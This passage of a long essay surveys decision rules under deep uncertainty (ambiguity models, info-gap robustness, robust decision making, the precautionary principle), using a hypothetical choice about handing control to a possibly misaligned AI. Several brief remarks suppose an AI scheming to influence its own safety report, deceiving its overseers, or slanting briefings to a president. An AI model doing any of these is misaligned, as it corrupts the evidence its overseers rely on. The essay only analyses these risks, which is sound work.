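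If they update their priors and choose afresh, both bet on red. The ticket holder then ends up with the plan worth 33 cents, although betting on red without a ticket was worth $3.33.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people avoid unknown odds out of habit, because in ordinary life somebody else may have fixed the odds against them. They think the habit makes sense only when there is such an opponent. This leaves some room for caution about AI, since a scheming AI that could influence its own safety report would be an opponent.

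### Ways to live with the inconsistency

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that people can fully have any two, but not all three, of the things they might want here: to respond to unknown probabilities however they like, to carry out every plan they make, and to base each decision only on what can still happen. He regards the choice among these as a matter of taste rather than rationality.

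Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider limit the freedom by allowing only sets of priors that are built to be consistent over time. If the set contains two priors, it must also contain a prior that combines the first one's probabilities for the report's conclusion with the second one's probabilities for what is true given that conclusion. In the report example, one prior puts p at 1 after "aligned", and another puts it at 1 after "misaligned". The set must therefore include a prior that puts p at 1 after both verdicts, and so at 1 before the report arrives. People then keep control from the start, for a score of 40, and no longer mind reading the report.

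This makes them consistent, but they have to disregard the one thing they knew, that p was 0.4. Siniscalchi notes that this approach is nevertheless the most popular in applied work. *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity* (Ilut and Schneider, 2022) reviews the use of ambiguity models in macroeconomics and finance, where the models help explain cautious behaviour and the extra returns that investors demand for uncertain assets.

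Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose that people stick to their original plan and adjust their updating to fit it. Under one version of their method, people reading the safety report would disregard every value of q below 0.4 if the verdict is "aligned", and every value above 0.6 if it is "misaligned". Full handover then scores 50 after either verdict, which no other option beats. But people would be inclined to trust the report when it was favourable and to think its verdict was backwards when it wasn't, which looks a lot like wishful thinking. Siniscalchi also has misgivings, because people who receive the same information could end up more or less uncertain depending on which options they had. He doesn't consider the method irrational, though, since someone who has decided to stick to a plan should expect their later judgments to depend on it.

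In Siniscalchi's own solution, people accept that they may later change their minds, work out what they will actually do at each stage, and choose the best plan that they will really follow. In the report example, they leave the report unread. He denies that this shows a dislike of information. If people could commit to handing over whatever the report concluded, they could read it and still have 60, and the option to respond to it could only help them. They give up the 20 points to prevent their later selves from changing the plan. Similarly, a person who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 need not enjoy risk, because the gamble has a higher average.

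Smokers who throw away their cigarettes restrict their later selves in the same way, and most people find that reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer that a craving for nicotine is physical, whereas people can change how they reason about probabilities if they dislike the results. Siniscalchi responds that we should first give people as much time as they need to reconsider. If they still prefer to keep control after reading the report, he sees no objective way to call that preference less legitimate than a craving.

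He seems right that it can be rational to give something up to commit in advance. But in a handover, the commitment would be a promise to give an AI permanent control even if a safety report indicated that it was misaligned. That promise is reasonable in the example because everyone is assumed to have no idea whether the report is right or backwards. Few real safety reports would be so uninformative, and once people are sure that a report is right seven times in ten, they no longer need the promise.

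Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule, and defend one under which people may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. After the safety report, each of the three options is best for some value of p, so people may still go ahead with the handover. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits them to. They add that, according to earlier work, no rule for sets of priors can do better.

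The drawback is that the rule often does little to narrow the choice. If p is between 0.1 and 0.3, it allows only full handover. If p is between 0.1 and 0.6, it excludes only the option of keeping control, and if p is between 0.1 and 0.8, it allows all three options.

### Using more than the lowest value

Other rules still choose one option but use more of the information in the set. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey several of them. The simplest applies Hurwicz's compromise to expected values instead of outcomes:

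score = w × lowest expected value + (1 − w) × highest expected value

If p is between 0.1 and 0.8, the expected value of partial delegation ranges from 35 to 70 and that of full handover from 20 to 90. If w is 0.6, keeping control scores 40, partial delegation 49 and full handover 48. People would hand over full control if w were below about 0.57 and keep control if it were above about 0.86.

This rule corrects a flaw in maxmin expected utility, which treats two options with the same lowest expected value as equally good even if one could turn out far better. But people now have to defend a value for w and both ends of the range. A government acting for many citizens might set w a little above one half, as a compromise between those who dislike unknown odds and those who don't mind them. The rule still ignores everything between the two ends.

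In 2005 Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a *smooth* rule that uses every prior in the set. People give each possible value of p a weight for how plausible it is. They then average the resulting expected values in a way that makes low ones count for more, for instance by averaging their square roots:

score = (weighted average of √(expected value))²

Suppose people think that p is either 0.1 or 0.8 and give each value a weight of one half. A plain average of the expected values favours full handover over partial delegation, by 55 to 52.5. Averaging their square roots and then squaring the result favours partial delegation, by 51 to 49. Functions that penalise low values more heavily move each option's score closer to its lowest expected value, and with a heavy enough penalty people keep control.

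The smooth rule separates what people believe about p from how much they dislike not knowing it, whereas a set of priors combines the two. It also prevents a single extreme view from determining the result. If people add the possibility that p is 1 and give it a weight of 1%, full handover's score falls by only about one point under the smooth rule, but from 20 to 0 under maxmin expected utility. However, people have to defend the weights, and those who can't defend a value for p may find it just as hard to defend a distribution over its possible values.

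Neither rule fully solves the problem with the safety report. With w at 0.6, someone using the mixed rule would choose partial delegation after either verdict. So would someone using square roots who initially thought the report equally likely to be right or backwards. Before the report arrives, when p is known to be 0.4, partial delegation is worth 55 and full handover is worth 60. Both people would therefore give up as many as 5 points to avoid reading the report, compared with 20 under maxmin expected utility.

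## 2001 onwards: info-gap robustness and its critics

Anyone who uses a set of priors has to set an upper limit on p, the probability of misalignment, and that limit determines the choice in the handover table. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, proposed a method that doesn't require one. People state the result they need and work out how wrong their best estimate could be before an option fails to provide it. According to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, the method grew out of work on mechanical reliability. Ben-Haim published a general version for decisions in 2001 and called it info-gap theory, after the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

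### How much error an option can tolerate

An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- **A best estimate.** Suppose people's best estimate of p is 0.1.
- **A family of widening ranges around it.** If the estimate is wrong by at most h, then p lies between 0.1 − h and 0.1 + h, and never below 0 or above 1. Nobody has to say how large h really is.
- **A required result.** Here it is r, the lowest expected payoff that people will accept.

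The *robustness* of an option is the widest range in which it still meets the requirement:

robustness = largest h such that expected payoff ≥ r for every p in the range

As with a set of priors, only the top of the range, 0.1 + h, matters for these three options. At that point partial delegation is worth 75 − 50 × (0.1 + h) = 70 − 50h, and full handover is worth 90 − 100h. Setting each equal to r and solving for h gives a robustness of (70 − r) / 50 for partial delegation and (90 − r) / 100 for full handover.

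| Required expected payoff r | Keep control | Partial delegation | Full handover |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 40 | Never fails | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 45 | Always fails | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 50 | Always fails | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60 | Always fails | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 80 | Always fails | Fails at the estimate | 0.10 |

People who need no more than 40 can keep control whatever the value of p. If they need 45, partial delegation can tolerate a larger error in the estimate of p than full handover can. If they need 60, full handover can tolerate the larger error.

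On a graph, each option's guaranteed payoff is a line that falls as the possible error grows. Full handover starts higher, at 90 against 70, but falls twice as fast, and the lines cross at an error of 0.40 and a payoff of 50. So the choice between the two depends on whether people need more or less than 50. An option's predicted payoff also has no margin for error. For example, full handover is worth 90 only if p is no higher than the estimate.

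Unlike Roy's floor, which applied to the result people actually get, these requirements apply to average payoffs. At r = 60, full handover still meets the requirement when p is 0.4, even though it has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. Ben-Haim (2010) allows people to set several requirements at once. If they also require the chance of catastrophe to be at most 20%, full handover tolerates an error of only 0.10, while partial delegation still tolerates 0.20 and becomes the better choice.

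Ben-Haim adds a second measure, *opportuneness*, for people who hope their estimate is too pessimistic. It is the smallest error that would make a windfall possible. If a windfall is an expected payoff of at least 95, full handover can produce one only if p is 0.05 or less, which means the estimate of p must be too high by at least 0.05. The other two options could never produce that much.

### The Sumatran rhino

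In the mid-1980s only a few small groups of Sumatran rhinos survived. Lynn Maguire and her colleagues used expected utility to compare ways to save them, and captive breeding scored highest. When conservationists tried it, rhino numbers didn't increase, and capturing wild animals seriously harmed some of the remaining groups.

Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005) reworked a simplified version of the decision in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*. They considered four possible causes of decline and estimated each option's chance of keeping a population alive for 30 years. That chance averaged 19.5% for captive breeding, 14% for a new reserve, and 9.5% for moving the animals elsewhere. Captive breeding gave a 90% chance of survival if the cause was poaching, but only 1% if it was "demographic accidents", the random events that can wipe out a small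 population. They judged such accidents the most likely cause.

They then let every probability and survival estimate be wrong by the same percentage. They report that the reserve overtakes captive breeding once errors reach about 15%, and that captive breeding becomes the worst of the three options beyond 40%. Someone who required only a 7% chance of survival should choose the reserve, which tolerates errors of about 34%, while someone who required 12% should still choose captive breeding, but with little room for error.

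Their formulas seem to put the reversal at a larger error. With errors of 20%, captive breeding still guarantees a 12.6% chance of survival and the reserve 10.4%. The reserve moves ahead only when errors reach about 41%. The order does reverse, but for people who think their estimates could be off by a quarter, the advice changes from the reserve to captive breeding.

The case illustrates the method well but is weak evidence that it works. Regan and colleagues made up the survival figures for illustration, and assumed only one threat was at work when the rhinos probably faced all four. They also chose a case in which they already knew captive breeding had disappointed, and nobody knows whether a reserve would have done better.

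### Is it maximin?

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006, under the heading "voodoo decision making". He argues in *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich 2022) that the theory's robustness formula is a version of Wald's maximin, and that engineers already knew it as the *radius of stability*, a measure of how much disturbance a system can withstand.

Info-gap robustness is a form of maximin because it can be described as a game against an opponent. The player picks an option and a width h, and the opponent then picks any p within that range. The player scores h if the option still meets the requirement and zero otherwise. A player who maximises their worst score will choose the option with the greatest info-gap robustness.

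Ben-Haim replies that maximin needs a known worst case, whereas his ranges usually have no outer limit. Even when people know the limit, the two methods can disagree. Suppose they know that the estimate of 0.1 is wrong by at most 0.5, so p is no higher than 0.6. Under maximin, they would choose partial delegation, because it guarantees an expected payoff of 45, against 40 for each of the others. But if they require 60, no option guarantees it, and Ben-Haim would have them choose full handover because it provides 60 over a wider range of p.

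Both men have a point. Ben-Haim accepts that any info-gap choice can be described as a maximin choice with a suitable range, and Sniedovich's claim is about the form of the mathematics. But the two methods maximise different things, and in this example they recommend different options. It isn't obvious that the difference favours info-gap, since people who insist on 60 when they can't be sure of getting it end up with a serious risk of catastrophe. Regan and colleagues suggest that when no option meets the requirement, people may decide to lower it, and lowering it seems wise here too.

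### When the estimate is badly wrong

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the analysis starts from an estimate that may be a wild guess. The range around that estimate is widened only until the option first fails, so performance beyond that point doesn't count. Suppose one plan meets the requirement for every p except values between 0.15 and 0.16, while another meets it up to 0.17 and fails everywhere above. Starting from 0.1, the first plan tolerates an error of 0.05 and the second 0.07, so the second counts as more robust although it fails for most values of p. If people have no reason to think the truth lies near their estimate, this ranking makes little sense.

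Ben-Haim answers that the method doesn't assume the estimate is correct, since it accounts for how wrong the estimate could be. But he concedes that changing the estimate usually changes the decision. He also points to theorems showing that, under certain conditions, a more robust option is more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities.

The handover table meets such conditions as long as it contains only the original three options. If people require 60, partial delegation succeeds whenever p is at most 0.3, and full handover succeeds whenever p is at most 0.4. Full handover therefore succeeds whenever partial delegation does, and in some other cases, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever anyone believes about p. An initial estimate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would lower both robustness figures by 0.1 without changing their order.

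However, people could have found the limits of 0.3 and 0.4 without any estimate. The estimate adds an impression of safety, because an error margin of 0.30 seems large next to a best guess of 0.1. That margin should not reassure someone who thinks p could easily be 0.8.

The estimate of p affects the ranking once some option does better when AI is misaligned. The crash defence programme pays 10 if AI is aligned and 90 if it is misaligned, so its expected payoff is at least 45 when p is about 0.44 or more. Partial delegation reaches 45 when p is 0.6 or less. With an estimate of 0.50, partial delegation tolerates an error of 0.10 and the crash programme tolerates 0.06. With an estimate of 0.55, partial delegation tolerates 0.05 and the crash programme 0.11. Raising a guess by five percentage points would therefore change the advice from giving AI some authority to building defences against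 it.

### What ecologists concluded

Ecologists took up info-gap theory with some enthusiasm but have since become more doubtful. In *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, McCarthy, an ecologist who had published several info-gap studies, says he now agrees with critics that the theory overstates how much uncertainty it can handle. His example is deciding how long to search a site for an invasive plant. The most robust search time depends on the initial estimates and on which of several equally reasonable formulas is used to widen the ranges around them. McCarthy points out that a best estimate plus a rule for spreading out from it is much like a probability distribution, so people who can't defend a probability distribution will struggle to defend the estimate and rule too. He still finds the method useful for checking whether a decision survives errors around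 a reasonable estimate.

His point about the ranges matters for a handover because p isn't the only unknown. People may have enough experience of partial delegation to trust its payoffs, but have only a rough idea of what full handover to an aligned AI would bring. This is what Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory*, calls an innovation dilemma, a choice between a promising new policy and a more familiar one. Suppose people require 60 and allow for errors both in p and in full handover's best payoff of 100. They then have to decide how to compare the two kinds of error:

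| An error of 0.10 in p counts the same as | Partial delegation | Full handover | More robust option |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A 5% shortfall in the payoff | 0.20 | 0.22 | Full handover |
| A 10% shortfall in the payoff | 0.20 | 0.17 | Partial delegation |

It is hard to see what evidence could tell them which comparison is right.

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the ecological studies and advised against using the method by default. They objected that it depends on the estimate and the choice of ranges, and that analysts bring in judgments of plausibility that the theory is supposed to do without. They also found that most studies considered errors in the numbers but not the possibility that the model itself was wrong. The same is true of everything in this section so far. Considering errors in p would not reveal whether the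 handover table has left out an important kind of AI failure.

### Searching for the ways a plan could fail

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described in 2003, doesn't need a best estimate. Analysts simulate a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions that are common to the cases where it misses its goals. They then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and run the simulations again. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* describes the aim as finding strategies that do relatively well across many possible futures, instead of the best strategy for one forecast.

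A small version is possible on the handover table. Suppose the plan is partial delegation, and it fails if its expected payoff drops below the 40 that people could have had by keeping control. Apart from p, the main unknown is how well people could recover if the AI turned out to be misaligned, which the table puts at 25:

| Payoff of partial delegation if the AI is misaligned | The plan fails when p is above |
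|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.70 |
| 35 | 0.88 |
| 40 | It never fails |

The plan fails only when misalignment is likely and recovery is also poor. People may not be able to learn much about p, but they can improve recovery, for example by keeping human staff in practice or limiting what the AI may do without approval. Someone who thinks p is 0.2 and someone who thinks it is 0.8 could both support such measures, even if they disagree about whether to delegate. This kind of analysis helps people design a better option, whereas info-gap robustness and the rules for sets of priors only rank the existing ones.

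Advocates have proposed applying the approach to AI policy by simulating AI developers, governments and users, who would each follow their own rules and respond to one another. Researchers would vary factors outside policymakers' control, such as the speed of AI progress, and policy choices, such as the strictness of regulation. The result would be an adaptive plan that sets out which steps make sense now and what new information should change the next ones. So far these proposals only outline how a study could work and include no findings about which policies are robust.

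The main obstacle is the simulation. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews the models economists use to study climate policy. The best known, DICE, dates from 1992. Researchers who checked its 2016 version against detailed climate models found that its climate component was badly calibrated, and the 2023 version replaced that component. Climate researchers can use physical laws and long records to correct their models, but nobody has a comparable record of societies handing their decisions to AI.

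Researchers also have to choose which futures to simulate. Partial delegation will look robust if they include few futures in which an AI deceives its overseers, and fragile if they include many. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds therefore has the same weakness as assigning equal probabilities to a list of states. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the conditions under which a plan fails instead of how often it fails, but people then have to judge how seriously to take those conditions.

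## 2005 to 2025: precaution, paralysis and the regulation of AI

Lawmakers had to deal with dangers of unknown probability long before anyone proposed handing control to AI. Many adopted the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should act against a possible serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. The principle began in German environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some form of it. The weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

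The Wingspread version looks easy to apply to a handover. Nobody can prove that an advanced AI is safe, so people should keep control.

### A principle that forbids every choice

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this kind of reasoning works only if people ignore the risks that precautions create. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. In 2001 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. Someone who applied strong precaution consistently would have to reject every possible limit, strict or loose.

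Sunstein repeated the charge in his book *Laws of Fear*, whose conclusion, *A Concluding Note* (2005), calls strong precaution "literally incoherent". He thinks people feel that the principle gives clear advice because they notice some dangers more than others. They mind losses more than missed gains, worry more about new dangers than familiar ones, and tend to think of nature as benign. These tendencies would make keeping control seem like the cautious choice, since a misaligned AI is a new, man-made danger and the diseases that an aligned AI might cure are old and natural. That doesn't show that the new danger is small.

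Sunstein (2005) still proposed a form of caution, the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of the same book. He wrote that people who face potential catastrophes and can't assign probabilities to them might do best to follow maximin. But this avoids his own objection only if at least one option is free of catastrophe.

### Gardiner's conditions

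Stephen Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, published in 2006, adds a fourth condition to Rawls's three, that the threats be realistic. In his example, one option pays $100 or gets the chooser shot, and the other pays $50 or earns a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds and doesn't much care about the extra $50 should take the second. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Gardiner thinks his version fits both ordinary insurance and climate change, because the costs of stabilising emissions seemed manageable to him while the damage from climate change might be catastrophic.

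It is less clear that people would lose little by forgoing the gains from AI, which are worth up to 60 points in the handover table. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that they would give up less than that, because they could slow down, "find the cure for cancer a bit later" and still enjoy the benefits once they know how to control AI.

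Suppose that waiting would reveal whether the AI is aligned, and that the delay would reduce an aligned AI's benefits by 5 points. Waiting would then yield 95 if the AI is aligned and 40 if it is misaligned. People would give up very little to guarantee at least 40, so Gardiner's condition would hold. But if research never provided an answer, waiting would mean keeping control for good, and people would lose the full 60 points. Whether AI meets the condition therefore depends on how much people could learn while they waited. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also stressed that people whom an aligned AI would have saved would die during the delay, and Bengio admits that rival companies and countries may not agree to wait.

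In 2013, the economist Jonathan Aldred proposed another reading, in which people can disregard the gains when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. If AI could cause such an outcome, the size of its benefits would not matter. However, this reading gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe, so it offers little guidance when every option could lead to one.

### When every option can end in catastrophe

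Suppose there is an outside danger, such as an engineered plague, that only a powerful AI with full authority could deal with. If it strikes, people who have kept control or delegated partially lose everything. Those who have handed over control get through it with a payoff of 60. Adding this state to the handover table gives:

| Option | AI is aligned | AI is misaligned | Outside danger strikes | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
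|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep control | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Partial delegation | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Full handover | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Every option now has a worst payoff of 0, so maximin gives no reason to prefer any of them. This is a milder form of the paralysis that Sunstein described, because maximin permits all three options, whereas strong precaution rules them all out.

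Small changes in these values would also break the tie. If a few people could survive the outside danger without AI, so that the worst case of keeping control was worth 1 instead of 0, maximin would favour keeping control. If a misaligned AI also left people with 2 instead of 0, maximin would favour full handover. Few people would want such small differences between disasters to decide their society's future.

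Other rules do give an answer. Leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst payoff, favours full handover because 60 is better than 40 or 25. Minimax regret, which favoured partial delegation without the outside danger, now also favours full handover, because its largest regret is 40 and each other option's is 60. Both rules still favour full handover if we allow for the AI being misaligned when the danger strikes, by splitting the new state in two so that full handover has a payoff of 60 with an aligned AI and 0 with a misaligned one.

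Philosophers and economists disagree about which choices count as precautionary. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might do nothing, and it would certainly harm the animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with the treatment and −12 without it, so Hansson considers it precautionary to leave the lake alone. But the largest regret is 5 with the treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours the treatment. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer this rule as a version of precaution because it gives some weight to missed benefits. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that precaution is a collection of different practices that cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak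 to strong.

### Who decides what is realistic?

Gardiner would ignore the outside danger if it were far-fetched, so somebody has to judge whether it is. That judgment can decide the outcome under minimax regret, which takes no account of how likely the danger is. People following that rule switch from partial delegation to full handover as soon as they add the danger to their list of possible states. By contrast, suppose someone maximises expected value and thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being misaligned if no outside danger strikes. They would keep control unless the chance of the outside danger was above 25%.

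The bioethicist David Resnik suggests judging whether a threat is plausible by scientific standards such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power, without estimating its probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, doubts this can work. A 0.01% chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% chance of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory isn't, so regulators need numbers to set each threshold. Once they have those numbers, he says, they might as well use them to weigh costs and benefits.

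That goes a little too far, because people may be sure that a danger is more likely than one in a thousand without being able to say whether its probability is 1% or 30%. Someone still has to set the threshold, though, and may have an interest in where it is set. A company that wants to sell a powerful AI has a reason to emphasise the dangers that only its product could address. An AI that writes a president's briefings, as in the question a reader put to Kokotajlo, could do the same.

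Judging outside dangers and misalignment by the same standard would help. If a plausible mechanism and the concern of some experts are enough to treat an outside danger as realistic, they are enough for misalignment too.

A careful search for dangers makes maximin harder to use. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main weakness of current AI risk analysis is that analysts can't list the possible catastrophes, partly because they expect future disasters to resemble past ones. The paper proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This should uncover dangers that people have missed, but the longer the list becomes, the more likely every option is to have at least one catastrophe among its possible results.

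### Always choosing the existing policy

Maximin can also fail by giving a definite answer that almost no evidence can change. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, shows this with a model of a referendum. A government knows how well people fare under the existing policy but not under a proposed one. Everyone votes for the policy that would be better for them. The government wants the highest average welfare, but the votes don't show how much anyone would gain or lose.

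Suppose everyone now scores 40 out of 100 and 90% vote for the new policy. Under that policy, its supporters would score between 40 and 100 and its opponents between 0 and 40. The limits on average welfare are:

- Lowest: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36.
- Highest: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94.

A government following maximin keeps the existing policy because the lowest possible average under the change is 36, compared with 40 now. Even if 99% voted for change, the lowest average would be 39.6, because supporters might gain almost nothing and opponents might lose everything. Only a unanimous vote could therefore persuade such a government to change anything.

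Under minimax regret, the vote matters. Keeping the existing policy could leave welfare up to 94 − 40 = 54 points lower than adopting the new one would, while adopting the new one could leave it at most 40 − 36 = 4 points lower, so the government adopts it. In general, the government adopts the new policy when the percentage of votes in favour is higher than present welfare, which is 40 here, whereas a simple majority vote takes no account of how well people are already doing.

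The regret rule would approve a handover that only 45% of voters supported, but few people would accept a permanent transfer of power that most voters had rejected. Voters in Manski's model also know which policy would be better for them, whereas people voting on a handover wouldn't know that unless they knew whether the AI was aligned.

A fixed preference for the existing policy is a different problem from the tie caused by the outside danger. Adding a point to one payoff can break the tie, but Manski's government keeps its policy after any vote short of unanimity, because it knows exactly what that policy provides. In the original handover table, people who keep control are also certain to get 40. Once an outside danger could reduce the 40 to 0, maximin no longer favors keeping control. Anyone who uses maximin to defend keeping control therefore needs evidence that the present course is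 safe, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Sunstein's two tests

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, returned to maximin with AI among his examples. He discusses four objections to the rule, starting with the one he finds weakest, that maximin is convincing only in trivial cases. People should of course pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but Sunstein agrees that real choices are rarely so easy. Eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the question is whether to follow maximin when it requires such large sacrifices.

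He answers the complaint about infinite risk aversion in the usual way, by saying that it assumes known probabilities. But he concedes that the complaint has some force when people know that the chance of disaster lies in a low range, for example between 0.02% and 0.05%.

Others deny that deep uncertainty exists. The economist Milton Friedman, following Savage, thought that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but this doesn't mean that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He asks how anyone could decide whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

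The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that total ignorance of the probabilities is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range, such as 1% to 5%. He largely accepts this, but thinks the rare cases still matter and that people are living with some of them now. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution without relying on ignorance, arguing that people can reasonably give more weight to worse outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

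Sunstein advises asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option pays 10 at best and −5 at worst, and another pays 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin favours the first. Sunstein would first ask whether the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death. He also points out that a society could spend so much on preventing twenty catastrophes of unknown probability that it had nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

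On the original handover table, his questions give different answers for the two steps from full handover to keeping control:

| Step | Rise in the worst payoff | Fall in the best payoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| From full handover to partial delegation | 25 | 25 |
| From partial delegation to keeping control | 15 | 35 |

Moving to partial delegation requires a moderate sacrifice and replaces a permanent catastrophe with a setback people can recover from. Going further and keeping control requires a larger sacrifice and protects people from a less serious harm. Sunstein's tests therefore seem to favour partial delegation, although he gives no formula and says the hardest cases require judgment.

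It is less clear that the tests avoid probabilities. With these payoffs, giving up a possible 35 points to save a possible 15 improves the average only if p, the probability of misalignment, is above 0.7. Someone who thinks 35 points is too much to give up may just think p is lower. The comparison is most useful when the possible gain and the possible loss differ so much that every credible value of p leads to the same decision.

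### The argument over extinction estimates

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They called such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has comparable records or a reliable theory for AI.

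In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it exactly and one who never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first was better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks enormously without anyone being able to tell from their record.

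Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such figures. They argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the risk could also be high, so the policies should do some good in that case too.

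Matthew Tokson, an American law professor, responded within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024). He points out that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. When a new technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he thinks they should follow maximin and regulate it. He also thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction from AI in parts: how likely researchers are to build AI that surpasses humans, how likely it is to be misaligned, and how likely it would then be to wipe people out. Each part has some precedent. For example, humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

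Dividing the problem up makes the reasoning easier to check, but it doesn't make the answer precise. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, their product could range from 0.8% to 51%.

The surveys don't settle the matter either. Tokson cites one in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5%. The two results can't both describe answers to the same question, because a median of 5% means that at least half of the answers were 5% or lower. Bengio thinks such figures are too weak to determine policy by themselves, but high enough to distinguish worrying about AI from Pascal's wager, in which a minuscule chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else.

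Tokson needs the estimates only to show that the threat is realistic, because maximin makes no further use of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor want a better justification before governments impose costly restrictions. But Tokson also accepts that regulation might be wrong if its uncertain costs outweighed its uncertain benefits. A strict follower of maximin couldn't accept that, so Tokson's position is closer to Sunstein's. He supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a ban. The governor vetoed it later that month.

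The demand for justification that Narayanan and Kapoor use to argue against restricting AI development also counts against handing control to AI. A government that gave an AI lasting authority over its citizens would be relying on the belief that p is low. If nobody can justify an estimate of p, that government would be exercising power on the basis of a guess.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to forecast AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but it doesn't apply to the events they had raised, which are too rare to produce a track record. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* recommended that governments make reducing uncertainty a policy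 goal and concentrate on *resilience*, the ability to limit damage and recover from it.

### Proposals for regulators

Phillips-Robins proposed changing Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, so that US agencies would include catastrophic risks in the analyses they already carry out. He also drafted principles for all agencies and an order requiring them to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with experts' estimates of how likely and severe they are.

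He rejects maximin for this purpose. His example is a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. A regulator who followed maximin would have to refuse it. Like Harsanyi, he thinks any choice officials make, even doing nothing, implies a view of the odds.

However, Phillips-Robins would require agencies to support their figures with a convincing argument in words whenever the result depends on a very small probability of a very large loss. For example, some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, even that chance could outweigh everything physicists hoped to learn.

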